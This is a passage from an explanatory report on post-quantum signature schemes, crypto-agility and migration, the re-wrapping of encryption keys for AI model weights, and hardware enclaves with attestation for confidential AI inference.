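An ML-DSA public key also consists of noisy equations, **t** = **As** + **e**, with a larger modulus. To sign a message, the owner shows knowledge of **s** without revealing it:

1. The signer picks a list of random numbers **y**, much larger than those in **s**, computes **Ay** and keeps only the leading digits.
2. The signer hashes the message with those digits and turns the hash into a challenge *c*, a block of 256 numbers in which most are 0 and the rest are 1 or −1.
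3. The signer computes **z** = **y** + *c***s**.
4. If any number in **z** is too large, the signer throws everything away and returns to step 1. Otherwise the signature is **z** and *c*, plus a few hints that help the checker with rounding.

The checker computes **Az** − *c***t**, which equals **Ay** − *c***e**. Because *c***e** is small, the result has the same leading digits as **Ay**, except in rare cases that the hints correct. The checker then hashes those digits with the message and accepts the signature only if the hash gives *c*. A forger would have to commit to the digits before knowing the challenge, then find a **z** with small entries that reproduces them. As far as anyone knows, that requires solving a hard lattice problem.

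The restarts in step 4 protect the private key. Without them, the largest values of **z** would reveal information about *c***s**, and someone who collected many signatures could work out **s**. Restarting leaves only values that would be equally likely whatever **s** was. ML-DSA-65, the middle of three strengths, takes about five attempts on average, and signing time varies with the number of attempts.

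ML-DSA relies on one more assumption than ML-KEM. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that NIST bases ML-DSA's security on both learning with errors and "a nonstandard variant" of a related lattice problem.

### How SLH-DSA signs with hashes alone

A simple hash-based scheme can sign a single bit. The signer picks two random secrets and publishes their hashes, then reveals one secret to sign a 0 or the other to sign a 1. Nobody else can work out an unrevealed secret, because that would require reversing the hash. Signing a message takes one pair of secrets for each bit of its hash. Each key can safely sign only one message, because signatures on two different messages would reveal enough secrets to forge others.

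To sign many messages, the owner generates many one-time keys and joins them in a tree. The owner hashes the one-time public keys in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This hash, the root, serves as the public key for the whole tree. Each signature includes a one-time signature and the neighbouring hashes along the path to the root, so the checker can recompute the root. Anyone who trusts the root can then trust every key beneath it.

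SLH-DSA applies this at a much larger scale, with more compact one-time signatures. Its smallest variant, SLH-DSA-128s, has 2^63 keys at the bottom, far too many for one tree, so it stacks seven layers of small trees, each with 512 one-time keys. The keys in one layer sign the roots of the trees in the layer below. The signer derives every key from one short seed and builds only the seven trees that a given signature needs. Signing is still slow because this takes about two million hash computations.

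Older hash-based schemes require the signer to record which one-time keys it has used, and restoring a server from an old backup could make it reuse one. SLH-DSA needs no such record, which is why its full name includes the word "stateless". It picks a bottom key at random for each message, and an occasional repeat does no harm because each of these keys can safely sign a few times.

An attacker would have to break the hash function to forge an SLH-DSA signature, so SLH-DSA is the most conservative of the three standards, and a lattice attack would not affect it. However, the NSA has not approved it for US national security systems, according to Bureaucracy Times. The agency allows other hash-based schemes in those systems for signing firmware and software.

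### What the new algorithms cost in bytes

A P-256 public key takes 64 bytes (Regenscheid, 2026). P-256 signatures also take 64 bytes, and RSA-2048 signatures take 256 (*NIST Narrows the Field*, 2026). The post-quantum algorithms need much more. All sizes in the table are in bytes, and the ciphertext column shows what the second party sends back in a key exchange.

| Algorithm | Public key | Ciphertext | Signature |
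|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| RSA-2048 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 1,088 | – |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | – | 3,309 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | – | 7,856 |

The comparison favors SLH-DSA-128s, which is designed to match only the strength of AES-128, while ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65 are designed to match AES-192. A faster variant of SLH-DSA with the same strength as 128s has signatures of 17,088 bytes.

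ML-KEM adds about 2 kilobytes to a TLS connection, which is small compared with an ordinary web page. Signatures add more because a connection contains several. A server typically sends two certificates, each with a public key and a signature, then signs the handshake. Those two keys and three signatures take 320 bytes with P-256 and 13,831 with ML-DSA-65.

For an AI developer, the burden depends on how often something needs a signature. Even the longest signature is negligible next to a terabyte of model weights, and slow signing hardly matters for a file released once, so SLH-DSA is a reasonable choice for signing models. The burden is greater for signed access tokens, because an agent might send a 3,309-byte signature with every tool call instead of the current 64 bytes. It is greatest for small devices. *NIST Narrows the Field* mentions industrial controllers with 8-bit processors and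 256 kilobytes of memory, on networks with fixed message sizes.

NIST's *Publications* (2017, last updated August 2026) includes an April 2026 draft of extra SLH-DSA variants for keys that are rarely used to sign. These variants limit the number of signatures, which allows smaller trees and therefore shorter signatures.

### Two candidates that failed

In 2022 researchers broke two of the competition's more advanced candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, on ordinary computers. Both had survived years of public scrutiny.

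Rainbow was a signature scheme and a third-round finalist. Its public key was a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature was a solution that matched the hash of the message. Such equations are hard to solve in general, but the signer could solve them easily by knowing the hidden pattern used to build them. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a private key at Rainbow's lowest security level in a weekend on a laptop.

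SIKE, a key encapsulation method, had got further. It had passed three rounds, and in July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth as a possible addition to Kyber. Its private key was an isogeny, a kind of map from one elliptic curve to another. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key at SIKE's lowest strength in about an hour on a single processor core. If traffic had been protected by SIKE alone, anyone who had recorded it could have read it that summer without a quantum computer.

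Both schemes were broken through features that their designers had added to older problems. Rainbow arranged its equations in layers to make keys and signatures smaller than those of its predecessor, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), and Beullens exploited those layers. In SIKE, each side had to publish the images of certain points under its secret map so that the other could complete the exchange, and Castryck and Decru used those images to reconstruct the map. The general problem of finding an isogeny between two curves remains hard.

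Cryptographers therefore kept working on both families. Of the nine additional signature schemes that NIST was still considering in 2026, four belong to the UOV family. A fifth, SQIsign, uses isogenies without publishing the points that attackers used to break SIKE, and its signatures are only 148 bytes long. Attacks have continued, though. According to *NIST Narrows the Field*, one from early 2025 pushed three of UOV's four proposed settings below their target strength and broke most of the settings proposed for SNOVA, a related scheme.

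The main lesson cryptographers drew was that nobody should depend on a single mathematical assumption, which is one reason many systems now use hybrids that pair a post-quantum algorithm with an older one. *NIST Narrows the Field* also defends the lattice standards by arguing that lattices have been studied longer and harder than Rainbow or SIKE. The point about effort is fair, but age alone offers little reassurance, since Rainbow and learning with errors both date from 2005. Designers also added the module structure in ML-KEM and ML-DSA to save space, but unlike Rainbow's layers, it has so far withstood every practical attack.

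### HQC, FN-DSA and the search for more signatures

On 11 March 2025 NIST chose HQC (Hamming Quasi-Cyclic) as the backup method of key encapsulation in case someone breaks ML-KEM. HQC relies on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message. Anyone who knows a code's design can make the repairs, but they are very hard to make when the code looks random. NIST's *HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection* describes the choice as the end of the phase that began in 2016. NIST passed over two other code-based candidates, BIKE and Classic McEliece.

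HQC is running late. NIST planned to release a draft standard in early 2026 and the final version in 2027, as SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm* reported. By September 2025 the standard had a number, which Robinson (2025) used in *FIPS 207*, a talk at a NIST conference. But NIST's transition report of October 2026 still listed the standard as under development, according to Bureaucracy Times, and NIST had no plans for another backup for key exchange. For now, ML-KEM is the only post-quantum key encapsulation method with a finished NIST standard.

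FN-DSA, the new name for Falcon, is also overdue. As Perlner outlines in *FIPS 206 Status Update*, the signer hashes the message to a target point and finds a lattice point close to it, which serves as the signature. Finding a close enough point requires a private description of the lattice. The smaller version's signatures are 666 bytes long, about a quarter the length of ML-DSA's shortest. Signing needs floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions. Small chips often lack the hardware for it, and it is hard to program so that the time it takes reveals nothing about the key.

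NIST staff submitted the FN-DSA draft for approval on 28 August 2025 (Kelly, 2025, *Quantum-Ready FN-DSA (FIPS 206) Nears Draft Approval from NIST*). NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), as updated in June 2026, still described the standard as in development, and NIST's news log listed no published draft by late October. *NIST Narrows the Field* projected a draft by the end of 2026 and a final version in 2027. FN-DSA would save space, but it would be a poor backup against a lattice attack because it also uses structured lattices.

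SLH-DSA already provides that insurance for signatures, but its signatures are long. To find something more compact, NIST called for further signature schemes in September 2022 and received 50 submissions. Non-lattice entries had to show a significant performance advantage over SLH-DSA. Only one of the nine remaining candidates, HAWK, uses lattices. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) allows about two years for the current round, so developers who need post-quantum signatures before 2028 will have to choose from ML-DSA, SLH-DSA and perhaps FN-DSA.

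## 2022 to 2026: crypto-agility in practice

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace a cryptographic algorithm in a working system without redesigning or stopping it. The 2024 standards will not be the last. NIST is still working on HQC, FN-DSA and further signature schemes, and researchers could still find weaknesses in the algorithms it has already approved. An organisation that hard-codes ML-KEM as it once hard-coded P-256 may have to repeat the same disruptive migration.

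*Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015) applied the idea to protocols. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the TLS standard, issued these guidelines for its own designers. Under the guidelines, a protocol is agile if it can easily move from one set of algorithms to a better one over time. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a NIST white paper, extended the definition to applications, hardware, firmware and infrastructure, and added the requirement that security and normal operations continue during the change.

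Much of the difficulty comes from human decisions. Housley observed that administrators hesitate to switch off weak algorithms because some customers might no longer be able to connect, so these algorithms stay in use long after experts advise against them.

### Finding the cryptography

The work starts with an inventory of every algorithm and key an organisation uses. A machine-readable inventory is called a cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM), a term used in PQShield's *NIST finalizes Cybersecurity Whitepaper 39*. Barker and colleagues want suppliers to provide such lists of the algorithms, protocols, libraries and certificates in their products. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA, in its advisory of 2 December 2026, also starts with an inventory and tells operators to triage equipment they cannot patch.

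Part of an AI developer's inventory might look like this:

| Where | Algorithm today | What it protects | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat service | Elliptic-curve key exchange, P-256 certificate | Prompts and answers | New server settings and a new certificate |
| Stored weight files | AES-256, with the key encrypted under P-256 | Weights | Encrypt the AES key again |
| Released models | P-256 signature | Proof of who made the model | New signing key, and an update to every program that checks signatures |
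| Server firmware | RSA signature | Software that starts the machine | Manufacturer's update, or new hardware |

The last column shows where the developer can expect trouble. Barker and colleagues advise ranking the entries by the importance of the data and by the time, cost and ease of migration. For hardware, the developer should fill in that column before signing the contract. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, suggests asking the vendor to demonstrate how to change the algorithm that checks a device's firmware. If this requires replacing the board, the buyer can still choose another product.

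No single tool will find every use of cryptography. A network scanner can detect which key exchange a TLS connection uses, but not how someone encrypted a file on a disk. A search of the source code finds calls to a cryptographic library but may miss an algorithm that an administrator chose in a settings file. A developer that rents computers also depends on the cloud company, which chooses the algorithms in its key-management service and hardware.

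### Identifiers and software layers

Computers that communicate can change algorithms only if each knows what the other is using. Housley calls an algorithm identifier a minimal step towards agility. In TLS, these identifiers are short numbers, and a browser opens a connection by sending a list of the ones it supports. Browser makers could therefore add a post-quantum key exchange without waiting for every website to support it, because a server that did not recognise the new number ignored it and chose an older method from the list.

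Early Wi-Fi lacked crypto-agility. Its first version had a single encryption method, WEP, and the designers had tied many details of the protocol to it. When researchers found that WEP was weak, specifying and deploying a replacement took a very large effort, according to Housley.

An identifier can name one algorithm or a complete set of algorithms. With four key exchanges, four signature methods and three ciphers, a designer needs 11 identifiers for the individual algorithms, or 48 for every possible set. Individual identifiers are easier to extend, but the software then has to determine which combinations are acceptable.

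A program gains agility by keeping cryptography out of its main code. The application calls a library to encrypt or sign something, and the library chooses an algorithm under a policy that the administrator sets. In an example from Barker and colleagues, the policy forbids new encryption with Triple DES, an obsolete cipher, but still allows decryption so that people can read their old files.

The application must also avoid assumptions about size. If a programmer reserves only 64 bytes for a signature, which is enough for P-256 but too small for ML-DSA-65, switching algorithms can require rewriting code instead of just changing a setting.

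Some programs are too old or too fragile to rewrite. For these, Barker and colleagues describe a gateway, a separate machine that intercepts the traffic and adds modern encryption. In a cloud system made of many small services, a proxy beside each service can do the same job, so the operator updates the proxies instead of the services. Such layers help less with the core of an operating system, where engineers often fix the choice of algorithms when they build it, and least with chips, because engineers can rarely add an algorithm after manufacture.

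### Re-wrapping the key to a weight file

Suppose a developer encrypts a 2-terabyte weight file with a random 256-bit AES key, called the data key. Servers need the data key to load the model, so the developer encrypts it under a P-256 public key and stores the result beside the file. Encrypting one key under another is called wrapping. The wrapped key is about 100 bytes, and a key-management service holds the private key that decrypts it.

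A quantum computer could find the P-256 private key and unwrap the data key, but it could not break AES-256. The developer therefore has to replace only the wrapping:

1. The key-management service unwraps the data key with the old private key.
2. It performs an ML-KEM encapsulation with a new public key, which gives it a fresh shared secret and a ciphertext.
3. It encrypts the data key with AES under that secret, and stores the result with the ciphertext. A label gives the algorithm and the version number of the new key.
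4. A test server unwraps the new record and uses the data key to decrypt part of the file.
5. The developer deletes the old record, including any backups, and destroys the old private key once no other file needs it.

With ML-KEM-1024, the new record is about 1,600 bytes, less than a billionth of the size of the file. Re-encrypting the whole file at a gigabyte per second would take just over half an hour, which is tolerable. But re-encrypting 500 checkpoints of this size would take more than 11 days, while re-wrapping their keys would take seconds.

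The version numbers let both methods coexist. A server uses the old private key for version 1 records, and every new file gets version 2. Counting the remaining version 1 records shows how much work is left, and when none remain, the developer can retire the old key.

The two layers should also match in strength. Housley notes that wrapping one key with another of a different size gives only the strength of the shorter key. By the same logic, the developer should wrap an AES-256 key with ML-KEM-1024, which NIST rates as equally strong, rather than with ML-KEM-512. If the original file used AES-128 and the developer wanted stronger protection, re-wrapping the key would not help, and the developer would have to re-encrypt the whole file.

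Re-wrapping does not protect copies that a thief already has. Someone who stole the file and its old wrapped key last year still needs only to break P-256 to read the file. A thief may also have taken just the wrapped key, since 100 bytes are far easier to smuggle out of a data centre than two terabytes. Re-wrapping leaves the data key unchanged, so by breaking P-256 that thief could decrypt any copy of the encrypted file obtained later. A developer who suspects such a theft should re-encrypt the file with a new data key and delete the old copies.

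### Combining two secrets

A hybrid key exchange runs an older method and a post-quantum one side by side. The most widely available version, X25519MLKEM768, pairs ML-KEM-768 with X25519, an elliptic-curve exchange of about the same strength as P-256.

The browser sends an ML-KEM public key and a 32-byte X25519 public value. The server replies with an ML-KEM ciphertext and its own X25519 public value, also 32 bytes. Both sides now share two 32-byte secrets. They join the secrets end to end and feed the 64 bytes and a hash of the conversation into a hash-based function that produces the AES keys. An attacker who has broken one method knows only one of the two secrets. The other still has 2^256 possible values, and a wrong guess gives keys unrelated to the real ones.

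Such a pairing would have protected anyone who relied on SIKE, because an attacker who broke SIKE with an ordinary computer in 2022 would still have had to break X25519. It offers less protection against a quantum computer, which can break X25519, leaving secrecy dependent on ML-KEM alone. X25519 may also be weaker than it looks, if Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). Hurst was less confident in that reading of the advisory, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already excluded those curves.

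Government agencies have disagreed about hybrids for years. The German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, recommended them because the new algorithms had received less scrutiny than the old ones. The NSA preferred ML-KEM and ML-DSA alone for national security systems because that was simpler. A hybrid needs more code and more testing, and an organisation that uses one may have to migrate again when the older algorithm is no longer acceptable.

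Barker and colleagues acknowledge that a second migration is a problem, but expect some organisations to avoid it by leaving the old algorithm in place if that adds little overhead. Keeping X25519 adds only 64 bytes to the 2,272 that ML-KEM-768 already uses, or about 3%.

The NSA's December advisory narrowed the disagreement. In it, the agency tells operators who need a hybrid to follow RFC 10024, an IETF specification. Valsorda reads this as explicit permission to use X25519MLKEM768, contrary to all the agency's previous recommendations, because speed now matters more than a tidy design. The guidance covers only operators who need a hybrid, so the NSA has accepted hybrids but not quite recommended them.

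Outside cryptographers reviewed Anthropic's lattice results in November. Their report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. X25519 and ML-KEM fit that description, but only ML-KEM offers any resistance to a quantum computer. A pair such as ML-KEM and HQC would provide two different post-quantum defences, once NIST finishes the HQC standard.

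The case for a hybrid seems strong for key exchange, because it adds little overhead and nobody can protect a conversation after it has been recorded. The case is weaker for signatures, because signers can still revoke a weak key.

Hybrid signatures are also harder to deploy. Both public keys need certification, and replacing a root of trust takes a lot of work because every program that checks certificates must be updated to trust the new one. Barker and colleagues describe an alternative with two separate chains of trust, one old and one post-quantum. The operator stops issuing certificates under the old chain when it is no longer needed. But a program that accepts either chain is only as safe as the weaker one. Hurst points out that clients remain exposed to forged certificates under the old root even if they already trust its replacement.

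### Negotiation and downgrade attacks

When two computers can choose between algorithms, an attacker can interfere with the choice. In a downgrade attack, someone between them alters their opening messages so that they settle on a weak algorithm both still support.

The Logjam attack, published in 2015, exploited the many servers that still accepted 512-bit Diffie–Hellman, a relic of US export rules from the 1990s. The attacker altered the browser's opening message to request this weak version. The server signed its half of the key exchange, but in the TLS versions of the time the signature did not cover the choice of algorithms, so the browser accepted it. Both sides then compared records of the conversation using check values computed from their shared secret, but an attacker who could break the 512-bit exchange quickly enough could learn that secret and forge the check values.

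TLS 1.3 prevents this downgrade because the server signs the handshake, including the browser's original list of supported algorithms. But the signature algorithm can itself become weak over time. Housley warned designers that a flaw in whatever protects the negotiation may let an attacker influence all the other choices. An attacker who could forge the server's P-256 signature could still steer the browser and server away from ML-KEM, even if both support it.

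Supporting more algorithms also requires more code, and programmers seldom notice bugs in code that rarely runs. Housley recommends measuring which algorithms people use and removing the rest. Having a choice of algorithms also lets administrators weaken security. After the BEAST attack on TLS, many sites turned off modern algorithms in favour of older and clearly weaker ones.

One remedy is to offer a few versions of a protocol, each with a fixed set of algorithms. Version 1 might use X25519 with P-256 signatures, version 2 the hybrid exchange with ML-DSA, and version 3, kept in reserve, HQC with SLH-DSA. Housley agrees that a single fixed set makes a protocol simpler and spares administrators from configuring it. But when an algorithm in the set fails, someone has to write, build and distribute a new version before anyone is safe.

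A backup version that is already installed would remove most of that delay. Housley's ideal is for every product to include two independent sets of algorithms, so that the second is widely deployed before the first fails. Operators would need to use both regularly, or they might not discover faults in the backup until they need it. Hurst similarly advises building the means of migration and exercising them in production.

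Downgrades are still possible with fixed versions, because an attacker can try to force an old version instead of an old algorithm. The POODLE attack of 2014 did this by making browsers fall back to SSL 3.0, a 1996 predecessor of TLS. The only way to prevent this is to refuse the old version. An AI developer can do that whenever it chooses for links between its own servers, where it controls both ends, but for a public service it has to wait for its customers to upgrade or cut some of them off.

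### How long earlier changes took

Past cryptographic migrations have taken decades. The first two rows below come from Barker and colleagues. The third, from Hurst, concerns DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the records that translate website names into addresses.

| Change | Beginning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| From Triple DES to AES | AES became a standard in 2001 | NIST disallowed Triple DES for new encryption from 2024 |
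| Away from the hash function SHA-1 | Researchers found a weakness in 2005 | NIST wants SHA-1 gone by the end of 2030 |
| Signed names for US federal websites | The government set a deadline of December 2009 | Some names were still unsigned in December 2026 |

In 2006 NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010. But some older systems could not work with anything else, so NIST had to keep making exceptions for them. Meanwhile the attacks improved, and in 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

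Housley found that SHA-256, the replacement, took more than five years to get from specification to widespread use, although writing the specifications and the code was fairly quick. Many vendors saved the new algorithm for their next major release, which administrators then had to install before changing the settings. For many consumer devices, the new firmware was hard to find or did not exist. Infrastructure providers refused to switch until all their potential clients could.

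The dates in the table exaggerate the problem in one way, because they follow the slowest users and most traffic can move much sooner. By late 2025, post-quantum protection covered over half of human traffic on Cloudflare's network, little more than a year after NIST finished ML-KEM. Browser makers had begun testing drafts before the standard was finished. A few companies supply most browsers and much of the web's infrastructure, and they can update both without anyone else's approval.

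Signatures have no such shortcut. Barker and colleagues note that the signature on a certificate authority's own certificate often has to last for decades, and dropping support for its algorithm would invalidate every certificate beneath it. The US executive order allows about five years for signatures, which is short compared with the move away from SHA-1.

Waiting to migrate has occasionally helped. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recalls that the NSA urged organisations in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later, it advised those that had not yet moved to save their money for post-quantum algorithms. Organisations that had waited therefore avoided a migration. With agile systems, those that moved early would have wasted less effort, and nobody would have needed to guess which advice would last.

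In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies had brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. That would be far quicker than anything in the table, but the task is also narrower, since a company can change its own servers without waiting for every customer and supplier to finish.

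### Measuring readiness, and what AI agents can do

Barker and colleagues propose four levels of maturity for judging an organisation's readiness. At the lowest level, each team picks its own cryptography and nobody has a full list of what is in use. At the second, managers have approved a policy, but not every team follows it. The third requires automated discovery tools and continuous testing. At the highest, executives receive regular measurements and developers consider agility in every line of code.

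These levels mostly describe policies and procedures, so an organisation could score well without ever replacing an algorithm. Outside measurements are more objective but cover only part of a system. Hurst notes that public scans can find unsigned government domains but cannot show whether agencies check signatures inside their own networks. The Cloudflare figure also includes only connections to public websites, not links between an AI developer's training servers or the wrapped keys beside its weights. A timed drill, in which engineers replace an algorithm in a working service and then remove the old one, would be more informative than either the levels or outside measurements.

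Coding agents might shorten the work. Jeff Wang, an executive at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, said in an interview that changing the encryption in large numbers of systems is not very different from patching them (Anthony, 2026, *Post-quantum encryption upgrades could fall to cloud AI agents*). His main figure is a 50% rise in merged code changes inside Cognition in the two months after it introduced a new kind of agent. It covers all kinds of code changes, and the interview describes no cryptographic migration completed by an agent.

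Wang's comparison is reasonable for the software work. An agent can search a codebase for calls to an old library, replace them and run the tests, and a file that no longer decrypts is an obvious failure. But programming did not delay the move away from SHA-1. However quickly an agent rewrites a server, it cannot update a customer's old device, and the administrator still has to decide when to cut that customer off.

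## 2015 to 2026: hardware enclaves and attestation for AI workloads

Better key exchange protects prompts and weights only until the server decrypts them. After that, the main protection is an enclave, which the processor seals off from the rest of the machine. Ordinary processors have offered enclaves since 2015, but running large language models in them became practical only once the protection also covered GPUs, which do most of a model's arithmetic.

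### From a few megabytes to whole machines

With Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, a programmer could place part of a program in an enclave and the processor would keep the rest of the machine out. The first chips reserved at most 128 megabytes for this. A small language model with 7 billion parameters, at one byte each, needs more than 50 times as much, and the enclave did not extend to a GPU. Developers also had to write software specially for SGX, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out. (TEE, for trusted execution environment, is another name for an enclave.)

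AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which reached cloud servers in the early 2020s, enlarged the enclave to a whole virtual machine. Cloud companies run many virtual machines on each physical computer, under a program called a hypervisor that can normally read all of them. SEV-SNP and TDX block that access. Developers can run ordinary software inside the enclave, but it then contains an entire operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that this gives an attacker more to attack than a small, purpose-built program would.

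Nvidia extended the protection to the GPU with its H100, announced in 2022. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with tens of billions of parameters. Larger models need several GPUs that constantly exchange data, and the H100 does not encrypt the links between them in confidential mode. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts these links.

### One confidential request, step by step

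Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their messages without showing them to Meta. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes how this works in unusual detail. The servers combine AMD processors with H100 GPUs. The steps below follow Meta's design, except that the step for releasing the weights key comes from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

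In a measured boot, a security processor on the AMD chip hashes the virtual machine's firmware, operating system kernel and start-up settings into a single value, the launch digest, before the machine starts. The start-up software contains the expected hash of the file system and checks the file system against it before continuing. A program in the file system then checks the application and the model before loading them. Altering any of these layers therefore either changes the launch digest or causes a check to fail.

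Intel's TDX records the firmware in one register and the rest of the boot process in others, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. Software can add a measurement to the other registers but cannot erase one. To add a measurement *m* to a register holding *R*, the processor replaces *R* with the hash of *R* and *m* together, so the final value depends on every measurement and their order.

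The processor encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to main memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. Each virtual machine has its own AES key, which the hypervisor can never access. The encryption also depends on the memory address, so a block copied to another address decrypts to nonsense. The processor also keeps a table of which machine owns each page of memory and checks it on access, because encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from putting back an old block at the same address.

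The GPU starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and it measures that firmware. The virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU, compares the measurements in it with Nvidia's reference values and shuts down if they differ. If they match, it and the GPU set up an encrypted channel for all data between them.

The GPU decrypts the data and processes it in its own memory, which stays unencrypted. Meta relies on this memory being hard to tap because it sits in the same package as the chip and runs very fast. Meta makes a similar argument for the unencrypted links between H100s, adding that nobody yet sells equipment to intercept them.

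An attestation is a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code running in an enclave and the kind of chip it is running on. AMD's version contains the launch digest, the versions of the chip's own firmware and a short field that software in the enclave can fill in. The enclave generates a fresh P-256 key pair and uses this field to commit to its new public key and a random number chosen by whoever requested the attestation. The random number proves that the attestation is new. The public key ties the attestation to this enclave because only the code inside has the private key.

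The chip signs the attestation with its own key, which is derived from its firmware versions and a secret fused into it at the factory. AMD issues a certificate for that key. A chip running older firmware has a different key, so it cannot pass as an updated one if the verifier checks the certificate properly.

A valid signature shows only that a genuine AMD chip is running something. The WhatsApp app therefore compares the measurements with a list of software that Meta has released. Cloudflare, a separate company, keeps this list and signs each entry. The app rejects any server that cannot produce Cloudflare's signature for its software. Meta could still release a malicious version, but doing so would leave a public record. The app also has AMD's root key and the oldest acceptable firmware versions built in.

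The expected values may have to come from several suppliers. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains that Intel's data can be used to verify the processor but not the firmware that Google supplies for the virtual machine, so Google publishes its own signed reference values.

Software that starts after a virtual machine launches needs to be verified separately. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how two applications on one virtual machine would have the same launch measurement, so either could obtain a key meant for the other. Meta avoids this by including proofs for each application in the attestation.

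**Release of the weights key.** The server now holds an encrypted weight file, along with the wrapped data key described in the previous section. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, it gets the data key like this:

1. The enclave opens a secure connection to the key-management service.
2. It sends the wrapped key and an attestation that contains a temporary public key.
3. The service checks the attestation, unwraps the data key and encrypts it under the temporary public key.
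4. The enclave decrypts the data key and uses it to load the weights.

An administrator who copies the service's reply gets a data key that only the enclave can decrypt. An altered enclave would fail the check in step 3 and receive no key. The server goes through these steps when it loads the model, not for each prompt.

The phone connects through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's IP address from Meta. It uses an anonymous credential to prove that it is a real WhatsApp client, so the request doesn't identify the user to the system that assigns servers. The phone then opens a TLS connection to the enclave, whose certificate contains the attestation, and sends the messages only if every check succeeds. The enclave passes them to the model over another attested connection and returns the summary, encrypted for the phone. The servers keep nothing between requests, so in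 a longer conversation the phone must resend the history each time.

### Who is shut out, and who must still be trusted

If all this works, the prompt and the weights cannot be read by the cloud company's administrators, other customers on the same machine, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. The administrators can still switch the machine off. The design also lets the cloud company show customers that it has no access to their data, if they trust its hardware and the chipmaker it chose.

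| Party | Kept out | Must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| User | The operator's staff and the cloud company | Chipmakers, the code in the enclave, the app on the user's own device |
| Owner of the weights | The cloud company, or a customer that hosts the model | Chipmakers, the code in the enclave, the key-management service |

Enclave users must trust the chipmaker, because anyone who stole AMD's signing keys could make an ordinary computer look like an enclave. AMD also excludes some attacks from SEV-SNP's protections, including those that infer secrets from how a program uses the processor's cache.

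Meta writes both the server software and the WhatsApp app that checks it, so a user who does not trust Meta has to rely on outside researchers to inspect both. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed the system, concluded that Meta could not target individual users as long as it did not collude with a partner such as Fastly or Cloudflare. It also warned that patterns in the encrypted traffic could reveal something about users' data.

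The key-management service is an obvious weak point for the owner of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's account on Amazon's cloud service and can then get the key with a small edit to the access policy, without attacking an enclave. A model owner can run its own key service instead, but then has to build it securely and verify attestations correctly.

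Users also need to be able to trust the code in the enclave. Publishing the source code is not enough, because whoever compiles it could add something. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and can compare its hash with the attested one. Some code may still be closed to inspection, even in a commercial service designed so that customers need not trust Cohere or the cloud provider. Cohere's *Security Model* for that service acknowledges that some of the low-level firmware is closed source.

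### Four companies' designs

Apple, Google and Meta all run such services, while Anthropic has published a research design. They differ most in how much outsiders can check.

| Design | Hardware | Status | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips; since 2026 also Intel, Nvidia and Google chips | In service since 2024 | All production software in compiled form, and some source code |
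| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | In service since 2025 | Hashes of the software; hired auditors see more |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors and Nvidia H100s | In service | Compiled software, for eligible researchers |
| Anthropic's confidential inference | A small virtual machine beside the AI chips | Research | A description of the design |

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, set the pattern for later systems. It describes servers built on Apple's own chips, with no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging. The user's device encrypts each request for a small group of servers, so breaking into one server exposes only a small share of requests. Apple also photographs server components at high resolution before sealing the machines, to catch tampering in the supply chain.

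The device will send data only to servers running software listed in a public log, and Apple promised to publish that software within 90 days of logging it. In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced rewards of up to $1 million, source code for some components, and tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac run the server software. Researchers still largely had to trust Apple's hardware. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) observed that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what an attestation can prove to someone who distrusts Apple.

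In June 2026 Apple began moving some of its most demanding requests to Google's data centres, where they run on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* requires at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers for any component that could leak user data, so a key stolen from one supplier should not be enough to fake a server. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, the two companies built an open-source version of the software that hosts the virtual machines. This partly answers the earlier criticism, although Apple still controls the software on both the server and the phone. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

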